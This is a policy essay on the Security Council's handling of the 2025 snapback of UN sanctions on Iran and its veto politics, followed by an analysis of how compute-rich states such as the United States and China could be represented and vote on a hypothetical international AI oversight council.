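The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then gradually broke its limits. On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany notified the Council, citing more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times what the agreement allowed. They had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They acted partly because the expiry date was approaching, and they wanted to finish before Russia took over the Council's rotating presidency in October.

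South Korea, which held the Council presidency in September, submitted the required draft. On 19 September, four members voted for it (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia) and nine voted against (Britain, Denmark, France, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia and the United States). Guyana and South Korea abstained.

Russia and China had drafted a six-month extension of the agreement in August, and on 25 September they asked for a vote on it. According to Security Council Report, Russia's first version would also have stopped the Council from considering the matter during those months, which would have disabled snapback. They had dropped that clause before the vote on 26 September, but every member voted as it had a week earlier. UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports that Sierra Leone wanted "concrete and timebound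 steps" from Iran and that Guyana doubted a technical extension would be enough. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York.

Both drafts fell five votes short, so no veto was needed to defeat them. The reversal still decided the outcome. If the nine governments that opposed the relief had instead proposed new sanctions, they would have had exactly the nine votes required, but Russia and China could have vetoed the proposal.

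### The disputed legal position

Russia, China and Iran call the snapback "null and void". They argue that Britain, France and Germany lost the right to use it because they broke the agreement themselves, by keeping some national sanctions on Iran and siding with the United States after it withdrew. Russia called the three governments "chronic violators" before the first vote, according to UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Russia also says that the three governments skipped the agreement's dispute procedure, so their letter did not count as a notification and the vote that followed had no legal effect.

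The Europeans have the better case on the first point. Resolution 2231 makes snapback depend on what the notifying government believes about another party's conduct, and does not require that government to have kept its own commitments. Most Council members dismissed an American attempt to trigger snapback in 2020 because the United States had left the agreement, which the Europeans never did. The objection about the dispute procedure is more serious, because the three governments started that procedure in January 2020 but then suspended it.

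Iran and its supporters also say that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council no longer has a role in dealing with Iran's nuclear programme. This adds little to their argument, because under its own terms the resolution does not expire if the sanctions have already returned. The dispute therefore depends on whether the September snapback was valid.

The UN Secretariat and the IAEA have treated it as valid, as France pointed out at a Council meeting in June 2026 (UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026)). No court has ruled on the question. The Council is unlikely to settle it with a new resolution, since each side includes permanent members that could veto the other's text.

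### What a veto can still stop

The sanctions are back, but enforcing them requires further decisions, most of which Russia and China can block. The 1737 Committee, made up of all 15 Council members, oversees the sanctions and decides by consensus. Its members have not agreed on a chair, so the Council's monthly president has filled the role. Russia and China stopped the committee from submitting a quarterly report that the United States described as "entirely factual". The UN Secretary-General proposed members for a panel of experts to investigate violations, but the committee never approved them.

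Unlike the committee, the panel has a fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* explains. Renewing its mandate therefore required a vote, which Russia and China could veto. The table compares that vote with the others since snapback began.

| Date | Proposal | For–against–abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Keep sanctions lifted | 4–9–2 | Fails; sanctions return |
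| 26 September 2025 | Extend the agreement for six months | 4–9–2 | Fails |
| March 2026 | Discuss the sanctions committee | 11–2–2 | Passes |
| 9 June 2026 | Discuss the sanctions committee | 11–2–2 | Passes |
| 17 September 2026 | Renew the expert panel for a year | 11–2–2 | Fails, because Russia and China veto it |

The last three proposals received the same number of votes, but Russia and China could veto only the renewal. The March figures come from a Reuters report in Dawn. Resolution 2231 could have reduced this problem by letting a restored panel continue until the Council voted to end it.

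The dispute has also affected the Council's other sanctions committees. In June 2026, Russia complained that European members were blocking the allocation of chairs for those committees because they insisted on including the chair of the Iran committee.

The United States accused Russia and China of vetoing the Iran sanctions panel to hide their own dealings with Iran (Gulf News, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). Russia replied that the panel had no legal basis. After the vote, the US delegation said it would focus on appointing a committee chair and updating the list of sanctioned people and companies (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*).

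Russia had already used its veto in March 2024 to end expert monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea. The rejected text would have extended the expert panel's mandate to April 2025 (UN Press, *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*). Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up their own monitoring team. Western governments could do the same for Iran. Such a team can publish evidence, but it has no UN mandate, so Russia and China can more easily dismiss it as partisan.

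### The months after the 2026 referral

The IAEA Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026. The next day, Russia and China again rejected the legitimacy of the UN sanctions committee, which left it unable to work (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). Russia and China vetoed the expert panel a week later.

On 27 October Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, addressed the Council and urged Iran to admit inspectors "without any further delay" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). On 7 December the Council discussed the Secretary-General's latest report on Resolution 2231, which included a summary of recent inspections (Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026)). Iran's deputy ambassador, Gholamhossein Darzi, called both the meeting and the report illegal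 and thanked Russia and China for opposing the meeting (Press TV's *Iran rejects politically motivated claims over nuclear program at UN Security Council* (2026)). Russia had made the same objection a year earlier, when it accused Slovenia, then the Council's president, of scheduling a debate on a "non-existent agenda item" (Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025)).

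The veto only partly explains why the referral has achieved so little. A referral in 2006 opened the way to the first UN sanctions on Iran, but in 2026 those sanctions were already in force again, so the Council had fewer new penalties to impose even if its members had agreed. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in September that Iran would accept verification only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

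### Voluntary limits on the veto

Removing the veto would require an amendment to the Charter, which all five permanent members would have to ratify. Reformers have therefore mostly asked them to use the veto less.

| Initiative | Commitment | Supporters | Does it cover proliferation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-Mexican declaration (2015) | Permanent members voluntarily refrain from vetoes in cases of mass atrocities | More than 100 states; France is the only permanent member among them | No |
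| Code of conduct (2015) | Council members do not vote against credible drafts to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes | More than 120 states, including Britain and France | No |
| General Assembly Resolution 76/262 (2022) | The Assembly debates every veto | Adopted without a vote; Britain, France and the United States were among the sponsors | Yes, but it does not restrict the veto |

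The 2015 French-Mexican declaration grew out of a more detailed French plan from 2013. Under that plan, at least 50 states could have asked the Secretary-General to determine whether mass crimes were taking place. If so, the permanent members would have suspended their vetoes, except where their vital national interests were at stake. A permanent member could probably have claimed that exception in most of the important cases. The declaration left out the 50-state procedure and stated a general principle of restraint.

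The code of conduct came from a group of small and medium-sized states, with Liechtenstein as its main advocate. It applies to elected members as well as permanent ones and needs no outside body to decide when it takes effect. But it covers only "credible" draft resolutions and does not define the term, so a signatory can still vote against a draft it considers unrealistic or partisan.

Neither text would have applied to the vetoes over North Korea's missiles or Iran's expert panel, because testing a missile or hiding uranium is not a mass atrocity. The texts fit the Syrian cases better, though Russia supports neither of them. Using chemical weapons against civilians is a war crime, and an inquiry that identifies the attackers could help prevent more attacks.

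Under Resolution 76/262, the General Assembly must meet within ten working days of any veto. The first such debate, in June 2022, was about the vetoes on North Korea. The Assembly discussed the Iran panel on 1 October 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). China defended its vote and blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal from the 2015 agreement and on two rounds of attacks on Iran. The European Union argued that no member should prevent the Council from working. The debate did not restore the panel, and the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, acknowledged that such debates "cannot substitute for effective" action by the Council.

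Since 1950, the Uniting for Peace procedure has allowed the General Assembly to recommend sanctions or even force when a veto prevents the Security Council from acting. But governments are free to ignore the Assembly's recommendations.

In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, UN members promised to step up talks on the veto, including on limiting its scope and use. They have not agreed on any limit since. At the General Assembly's annual debate on the veto in November 2025, then-president Annalena Baerbock called repeated vetoes a "poster child" for global gridlock.

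### Have vetoes become rarer?

Vetoes have become more common since the two initiatives of 2015. Permanent members vetoed roughly a dozen drafts in the ten years to the end of 2015 and more than 30 in the following ten. The debates required since 2022 have not reversed the trend. Permanent members vetoed about ten drafts from 2018 to 2021 and about 20 from 2022 to 2025.

The initiatives may have had some effect despite these numbers. Wars in Syria, Ukraine and Gaza led to many of the vetoes, and there might have been more without the initiatives. Vote counts also omit drafts that sponsors withdrew or never submitted because they expected a veto. Resolution 76/262 may even encourage sponsors to push for a vote they expect to lose, since a veto now guarantees a public debate.

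The voluntary limits seem to have changed little, judging by which states support them. Britain and France, the only permanent members to support the code of conduct, last cast a veto in 1989. China, Russia and the United States, which have cast all the vetoes since then, have not signed either of the 2015 texts.

### The case for the veto

The veto's defenders argue that the Council cannot enforce its decisions against a great power without risking war. The founders of the UN also wanted to keep the great powers inside the organisation. The United States had never joined the League of Nations, and Germany, Japan and Italy had left it. When smaller states attacked the veto at the San Francisco conference in 1945, the American senator Tom Connally told them they could defeat it only by tearing up the Charter, and ripped up a draft.

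This is a strong argument against using force or heavy sanctions against a permanent member. It does not apply to most of the vetoes described here, which protected a partner and often stopped only an inquiry or an expert panel. Renewing the Iran panel for a year, for example, would not have started a war. The permanent members could give up their vetoes over fact-finding and keep them over force and sanctions. Russia and China could reply that an inquiry is often a step toward sanctions or force, and their experience over Libya makes this worry easier to understand. But they could still veto those measures.

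A more practical defence of the veto is that sanctions work badly without the great powers' cooperation. China accounts for nearly all of North Korea's trade and bought most of Iran's oil exports before the war of 2026. Under snapback, China and Russia could not block the return of sanctions on Iran, but both can still decline to enforce them. More than a year later, Iran had not readmitted inspectors to the bombed sites.

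The restored sanctions may still have had some effect. They gave other governments a legal duty to act, and the European Union reimposed its own measures within two days. It is very hard to tell how much pressure the restored sanctions added, because the United States already had heavy sanctions on Iran and then went to war with it.

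## How compute-rich states could be represented in an AI council

China and the United States can each veto action in the Security Council. Together they have about four-fifths of the world's compute, the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. If governments agreed to limit the most powerful AI systems, they would probably want an AI council, a small body of states to oversee the agreement. That council would need both countries' cooperation, and it might have to decide whether one of them had broken the rules.

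### AI bodies at the end of 2026

None of the international AI bodies that governments have created so far appears to have the power to find a state in breach.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a scientific panel on AI with 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, so Americans can hold at most 5% of the seats. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The resolution sets no voting rule for the panel, but this matters little because the panel's main product is a yearly summary of research that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and leaves out military uses.

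The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, although the list included two Americans. IISD reports that Germany also got two places.

Twenty-nine governments signed the agreement founding China's project, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, as well as Russia, Brazil and a few others (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had ratified the agreement, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

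WAICO has a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. SESEC does not say how large the Council is, what majorities it needs or how it fills its seats. The organisation's priorities are training, technology sharing and support for the UN, so the Council may never need to judge a breach. SESEC's list of 37 members does not include the United States, Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands.

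The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a binding treaty on AI and human rights. Every party has a seat in its Conference of the Parties, which adopts its own rules of procedure by consensus. The convention does not create a smaller council or give any state extra votes for its technology.

OpenAI's leaders called in 2023 for something like an IAEA for superintelligence, and a UN advisory body decided in 2024 not to recommend an AI agency for the time being. Neither explained how such an agency's members should vote.

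### Where the chips are

Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. World capacity has reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI (2026).

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%. The estimates are based on customs records and domestic production data.

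Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, studied nine companies that rent out computing power over the internet and hold about 70% of the public cloud market. They counted the companies' cloud regions, which are clusters of large linked data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives their results. AI chips were present in 132 of the 225 regions, spread across 33 countries. Twenty-four of these countries had chips suited to training new models, while nine had only chips suited to running finished ones. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa.

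Counting regions is a good way to tell which countries have any AI compute, but a poor way to tell how much they have. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions (20%), although it has 72% of the compute. One reason is that the count ignores size. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The count also leaves out chips that companies keep for their own use.

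*Compute North vs. Compute South*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), divided countries more simply into a "Compute North" that can train models, a "Compute South" that mostly runs them, and a "Compute Desert" with no public cloud AI chips. An OECD pilot for 2023 found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, but it covered six companies instead of nine and included regions without AI chips, so comparing it with the nine-company count does not show a trend.

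Smuggling makes the figure for China uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total. The gap between the low and high estimates is nearly 8% of world capacity. Trade statistics are also inconsistent. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

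China almost certainly ranks second whichever estimate is right. The uncertainty matters more for the states below it, because customs records may list chips in Malaysia that are now in China.

### Four ways to credit a state with compute

A treaty could credit a state with the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own, the chips it can switch off or license, or the chips its developers use.

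Counting compute by territory is the easiest method to check, because inspectors can visit a building and count the hardware inside. It also identifies the government that can let inspectors in or cut off the electricity. But as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, many large systems are available remotely, so their location does not determine who uses them.

The United States does at least as well when compute is counted by ownership. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. That figure excludes all other American owners, such as SpaceX.

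American companies also run many data centres abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 775 projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. If that share holds for all compute outside the United States, and American companies run all of the 72% located at home, they operate 72% + 0.48 × 28%, or about 85% of the world total. If they run none of the compute in China, the figure is about 81%. Both figures are rough because investment is only a proxy for chips.

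Licensing power is even more lopsided. Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, so American export law could apply to most of these chips when they were sold. It gives the US government less control after the sale. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch, so the government can refuse a foreign data centre new chips but cannot simply turn off the old ones. The company that operates the centre can turn them off, so Richardson and colleagues see American operators as a second means of control, alongside export controls.

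Compute use is the hardest to measure. Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, and Epoch AI warns that its ownership data do not track usage. A treaty that counted use would have to require cloud companies to report their customers, and the totals would change whenever a developer signed a new contract. The treaty would also have to specify which developers count, since most AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories, though Epoch AI expects their share to grow.

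A country's companies and its territory also play different roles in the rest of the industry. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine of them and Swiss territory to one, while Vietnamese companies are linked to one and Vietnamese territory to four. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link by itself establishes government control.

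### A data centre in Jakarta

In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported on a data centre in Jakarta that three or four governments could claim. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought 32 racks of Nvidia servers containing about 2,300 advanced chips for use by INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. Indosat's controlling shareholder is a joint venture between Ooredoo of Qatar and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong.

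| Measure | State credited | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Indonesia | The building is in Jakarta |
| Ownership | Indonesia, or Qatar and China if parent companies count | Indosat bought the servers; Qatari and Hong Kong groups control Indosat |
| Licensing | United States | American export law covers Nvidia's chips |
| Use | China | The customer is in Shanghai |

American rules did not forbid the arrangement, and Epoch AI notes that they generally allow Chinese customers to use cloud compute outside China. The site has well under 0.1% of world capacity, which would be too little to earn any state a seat, but larger overseas data centres raise the same question.

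Each answer in the table suits a different task. Inspectors would need Indonesia's permission to enter. If INF Tech trained a forbidden model there, China would have the most direct authority over the people who did it. Only the United States could stop Indosat from buying more Nvidia chips.

Territory is probably the best of the four bases for allocating seats. It gives weight to the governments that would have to admit inspectors, and it doesn't require tracing shareholders, which the International Court of Justice declined to do for ships in 1960. But a country could earn a seat by hosting chips that mostly serve foreigners. That seems tolerable for a seat with one vote, but much less so for a seat with a veto.

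### How quickly a ranking goes out of date

World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that pace, a country that starts with 5% of the total and adds no chips would have 1.5% after one year and less than 0.5% after two. The IMF reviews its members' quotas at least every five years. If an AI council waited five years to update its list of compute-rich states, world capacity would grow almost 400-fold at this rate, and the original list would reflect only a tiny fraction of the chips in existence. Growth may well slow, but not enough to make a fixed list sensible.

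Britain, Germany and Japan, once leading supercomputing powers, are no longer in contention because they had only marginal shares of AI supercomputers by 2025. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI clusters and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. China's 10% in the newer data does not mean that its share fell, because that data tracks chip shipments rather than known clusters.

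Future compute is harder to estimate than existing compute. The Federal Reserve (2026) charted planned clusters up to 2030 but left out China because so little is known about its plans. It also treated the figures for China's existing systems as lower bounds. A ranking based on announced projects would reward governments and companies for making announcements.

A treaty could avoid most of this by recalculating shares every year and counting only chips that a state has declared and inspectors have verified. This would give states near the threshold a reason to declare their chips, but not the United States or China, which would both qualify even if they hid a large share of theirs. Counting chips also rewards a state for building more of them, a flaw shared by the Montreal Protocol's original consumption test.

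Seats could go to the five states with the most compute or to every state above a fixed share of the total. A top-five rule always fills its seats, but the difference between fifth and sixth place may be smaller than the error in the data. With a 5% threshold, the United States and China would qualify, and at most three other states could, because all states besides those two together have 18%.

### Chip-making states

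Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan would get little credit under any of the four measures, yet AI companies could not build large data centres without them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI explains that the chips also need TSMC's advanced packaging and specialised fast memory. South Korean companies make most of this memory, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Japan supplies essential materials and equipment.

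These governments could enforce a limit by withholding supplies, and their companies' sales records would be among the best checks on what other states declare. They have more leverage over China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

Other treaty bodies have treated suppliers as a separate category. The first IAEA Board had seats for uranium producers, and mineral exporters have their own group on the Seabed Authority's Council. The uranium seats disappeared once the Agency no longer needed them, and supplier seats on an AI council could disappear too if the United States or China learned to make the whole chip at home. Huawei is still far from that. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory.

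Compute suppliers should probably not share a category with the largest users. A cap on training would reduce suppliers' sales, whereas it would restrict what American and Chinese developers can do. Grouping suppliers with users would also make it unclear whose interests the group protects.

Taiwan is the most awkward case. China regards it as part of its own territory and would almost certainly oppose its membership. The World Trade Organization admitted Taiwan in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", which avoids calling it a state. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites in Taiwan although Taiwan is not a member. An AI agreement could copy the IAEA arrangement and inspect TSMC's factories, but the most important producer would then have no vote. South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan could take turns in one or two supplier seats, which would at least give the council members who know the industry,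 although they would not represent Taiwan.

### Who bears the limits and who bears the risks

A cap on training would cost a country without AI data centres almost nothing directly, while the United States would have to restrain an industry whose investment is approaching $1 trillion a year. If the United States left the agreement or never joined, the other states could place at most 28% of the world's compute under inspection. Compute-rich states can therefore argue that if other members could easily outvote them, the council would lose the members it most needs.

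The United States has already objected to a panel that only writes reports. It told the General Assembly that it would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to the influence of authoritarian governments, Inquirer reports. A council able to accuse American companies of a breach would presumably meet stronger resistance. However, the US position could change, and the objection concerned who might control the body as well as the principle of ceding authority.

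Some states with chips could threaten to leave more credibly than others. The United States designs most chips and could continue alone. China makes far fewer, but American export controls already restrict what it can buy, so it would have less to lose than a state that can still buy freely. Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates could host large data centres, but neither could credibly threaten to leave if the remaining members agreed to stop supplying chips. This argument supports special treatment for the United States and China, and perhaps for a few suppliers, but hardly for every state that might rank in the top five.

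Other states would bear risks they cannot control. An AI system that helps someone attack a power grid or design a pathogen can cause harm far from the data centre where it runs. At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", and added, "Every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

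If all 193 UN members joined an AI agreement, the 33 countries with public cloud AI chips would make up about one in six members, and they could not block a two-thirds vote in the plenary even if they voted together. Compute-rich states could expect more influence in a council, where most of the other members would have no seat.

States without compute can still bargain, because American companies want sites, electricity and customers abroad, and host governments can refuse access. WAICO's first priority is building AI capacity in developing countries, which suggests that many of these governments would ask for help with that in return. The IAEA's founders similarly offered states help with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for accepting inspections.

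### An invented vote on a council of 25

A hypothetical AI council can help compare ways of representing compute-rich states. It has 25 members with one vote each, and five of them hold compute seats. Inspectors accuse one of the five of training a forbidden model. The council votes 17 to 4 in favor of the finding, with four abstentions. The accused state, two allies in compute seats and one ordinary member vote no, while the other two compute states vote yes.

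| Rule | If the accused votes | If the accused may not vote |
|---|---|---|
| Majority present and voting | Passes, 17–4 | Passes, 17–3 |
| Two-thirds of all members (17) | Passes exactly | Passes exactly |
| Two-thirds of all members, unless a majority of the compute chamber objects | Fails, three of five object | Passes, two of four object |
| Two-thirds of all members and a majority of the compute chamber in favour | Fails, two of five in favour | Fails, two of four in favour |
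| Veto for each compute state | Fails | Fails, because either ally can veto |
| Consensus | Fails | Fails, three members still object |

The last entry is consensus minus the accused. Under this rule, the two allies and the ordinary member that voted no would all have to drop their objections.

The two-thirds rule leaves no margin here, so a single abstention among the 17 supporters would defeat the finding.

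### Seats without extra blocking power

Designated seats guarantee that compute-rich states take part without letting them block a decision on their own. On the hypothetical council, nine members must withhold support to defeat a finding under the two-thirds rule, so five compute-rich states would need four others to join them. Under a simple majority, they would need more than four.

Drafters would find it easier to define seats for compute-rich states than the IAEA found it to define seats for "advanced" states. The IAEA searched for criteria of "advanced" for a long time without success. Drafters could measure compute in a common unit, H100-equivalents, and would not face a comparison like that between uranium mining and reactor research. They would still have to choose whether to attribute compute to states by territory, ownership, licensing or use, but that choice would probably not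 change how the United States and China rank relative to each other.

The alternative is to place capability seats within regional quotas, as the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties do. Judging by public cloud data centres, Brazil and South Africa would have no rivals for the South American and African compute seats. This would spread the seats widely, but the amount of compute behind each seat would vary greatly by region. Brazil and South Africa each have a tiny share of the world's compute.

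Regional seats also leave the final choice to an election. The plenary is unlikely to reject the United States or China, because other members want their cooperation, but Russia's defeats at the OPCW show that a large industry does not guarantee votes. A treaty could combine the two methods by reserving a seat for any state above a high share of compute, such as 5%, and filling the other compute seats by region.

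### A compute chamber

A compute chamber, in which a majority of the compute states can block a decision, protects them as a group without giving each one a veto. It also saves the accused in the invented vote, where three no votes out of 25 defeat 17 in favour because those three are a majority of the compute states.

Recusal helps in this case partly because the chamber has an odd number of seats, five. An accused state that votes needs two allies to block the finding. If it is recused, three of the remaining four members must object, so it needs three allies. In a chamber of four, as at the Seabed Authority, it needs two allies either way, so the choice between four seats and five could decide a case.

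The drafters must also specify whether a blocking majority is counted from votes cast or from all eligible members. Suppose one of the two compute states that voted yes abstains instead, and an ordinary member that had abstained votes yes, so the total is still 17. With the accused recused, the chamber then has two votes against, one in favour and one abstention. The two allies voting against are a majority of the three votes cast, so they block the finding under the first rule, but they are only half of the four eligible members, so it passes under the second.

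In practice, a chamber would not protect its members equally. If Japan, South Korea, Britain or the Gulf states took the remaining seats, the United States could probably find two allies more easily than China could. China would therefore have reason to prefer an individual veto, or a chamber whose members are chosen by region. The United States might also reject a chamber, because four other states could together impose a limit it opposes on most of the world's compute.

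The chamber makes more sense for decisions that apply to all compute-rich states, such as a lower cap on training or a new inspection fee. These decisions burden all its members, and the vote is a fair sign of whether they will comply. A finding against one member doesn't burden the others, and they may even benefit if it stops a competitor that was cheating.

### Votes in proportion to compute

If votes were proportional to compute, the United States would have 72% of them and could pass alone any decision that needed a simple majority or two-thirds. Other states would then have little reason to join. A mixed formula could distribute half the votes equally and half by compute. On a council of 25, each member would get 2% of the votes from the equal half. If members' shares of the council's compute matched their shares of world compute, the United States would have 38% of the votes (2% +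 36%) and China 7%.

With 38%, the United States could still block a two-thirds decision alone. To prevent this, the share of votes that depends on compute, w, must satisfy

4(1 − w) + 72w ≤ 33⅓

which means that w can be at most about 43%.

Weighting also makes a finding depend heavily on who the accused is. Suppose that in the hypothetical vote, the five compute states have 72%, 10%, 4%, 4% and 4% of compute, and the other 20 members share the remaining 6% equally. Half the votes are divided equally among all members, and half in proportion to compute. The accused's two allies each have 4% of compute.

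| Accused state | Votes for | Votes against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state with 72% of compute | 43% | 48% | 9% |
| The state with 10% of compute | 74% | 17% | 9% |

The same number of governments support the finding in both rows. Against the largest state, it fails even if only a simple majority is required, but against the second-largest it passes with well over two-thirds of all votes. China would hardly accept such a rule if the United States were the largest.

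Weighted votes are more common in joint projects, where members put in money and share the product. ITER, an international fusion power project, gives the European Union about 45% of the votes and each other member about 10%, but many decisions need unanimity (*Lit review of some international organisations*). William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, two researchers on AI and its long-term effects, argued in 2025 that an international project to build advanced AI could be modelled on Intelsat, a satellite organisation that gave members votes according to their investment, which was based on how much they used the system.

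Intelsat's rules from 1973 limited the largest member's power. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes. A major decision normally needed at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, but it also passed if all but three governors supported it, whatever their share of the votes. On the hypothetical council, a similar override would need 22 of the 25 members, so the finding, with 17 in favor, would not meet it.

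MacAskill and Hadshar's proposal comes from researchers, not a government, and concerns building AI together rather than policing others. An investor that loses a vote at Intelsat may get a satellite it did not want, whereas a state that outvotes inspectors on an AI council may get away with a breach. Weighted votes would also revive an old dispute, since developing countries campaigned against them in international organisations in the 1960s and 1970s, as Forethought notes.

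### Vetoes, or no privilege at all

An individual veto would reassure the United States and China most, but it would let either of them block a finding against itself. Requiring a state to recuse itself from its own case would not solve this if an ally also had a veto. A veto limited to changes in the training cap would do much less harm, because the existing cap would stay in force if a state vetoed a change.

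At the other extreme, compute-rich states could have no special rights and compete for ordinary regional seats. This is the simplest rule, and it cannot go out of date. The largest states would probably still win seats most of the time, as they do at ICAO and the IMO. But a government whose largest industry is at stake may not accept the risk of losing an election, and a council that made rules without either of the two main AI powers as a member would have trouble getting them to comply.

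An AI agreement could also give compute-rich states special weight in deciding when it takes effect, rather than in each vote. The Kyoto Protocol took effect only after at least 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. An AI agreement could similarly require ratification by states with a certain share of the world's compute. At present, any requirement above 28% would make American ratification necessary, and any above 90% would make China's necessary too. With a requirement above 90%, neither would have to limit itself while the other stayed outside. Neither would gain the power to block a later finding, though either could still threaten to withdraw.
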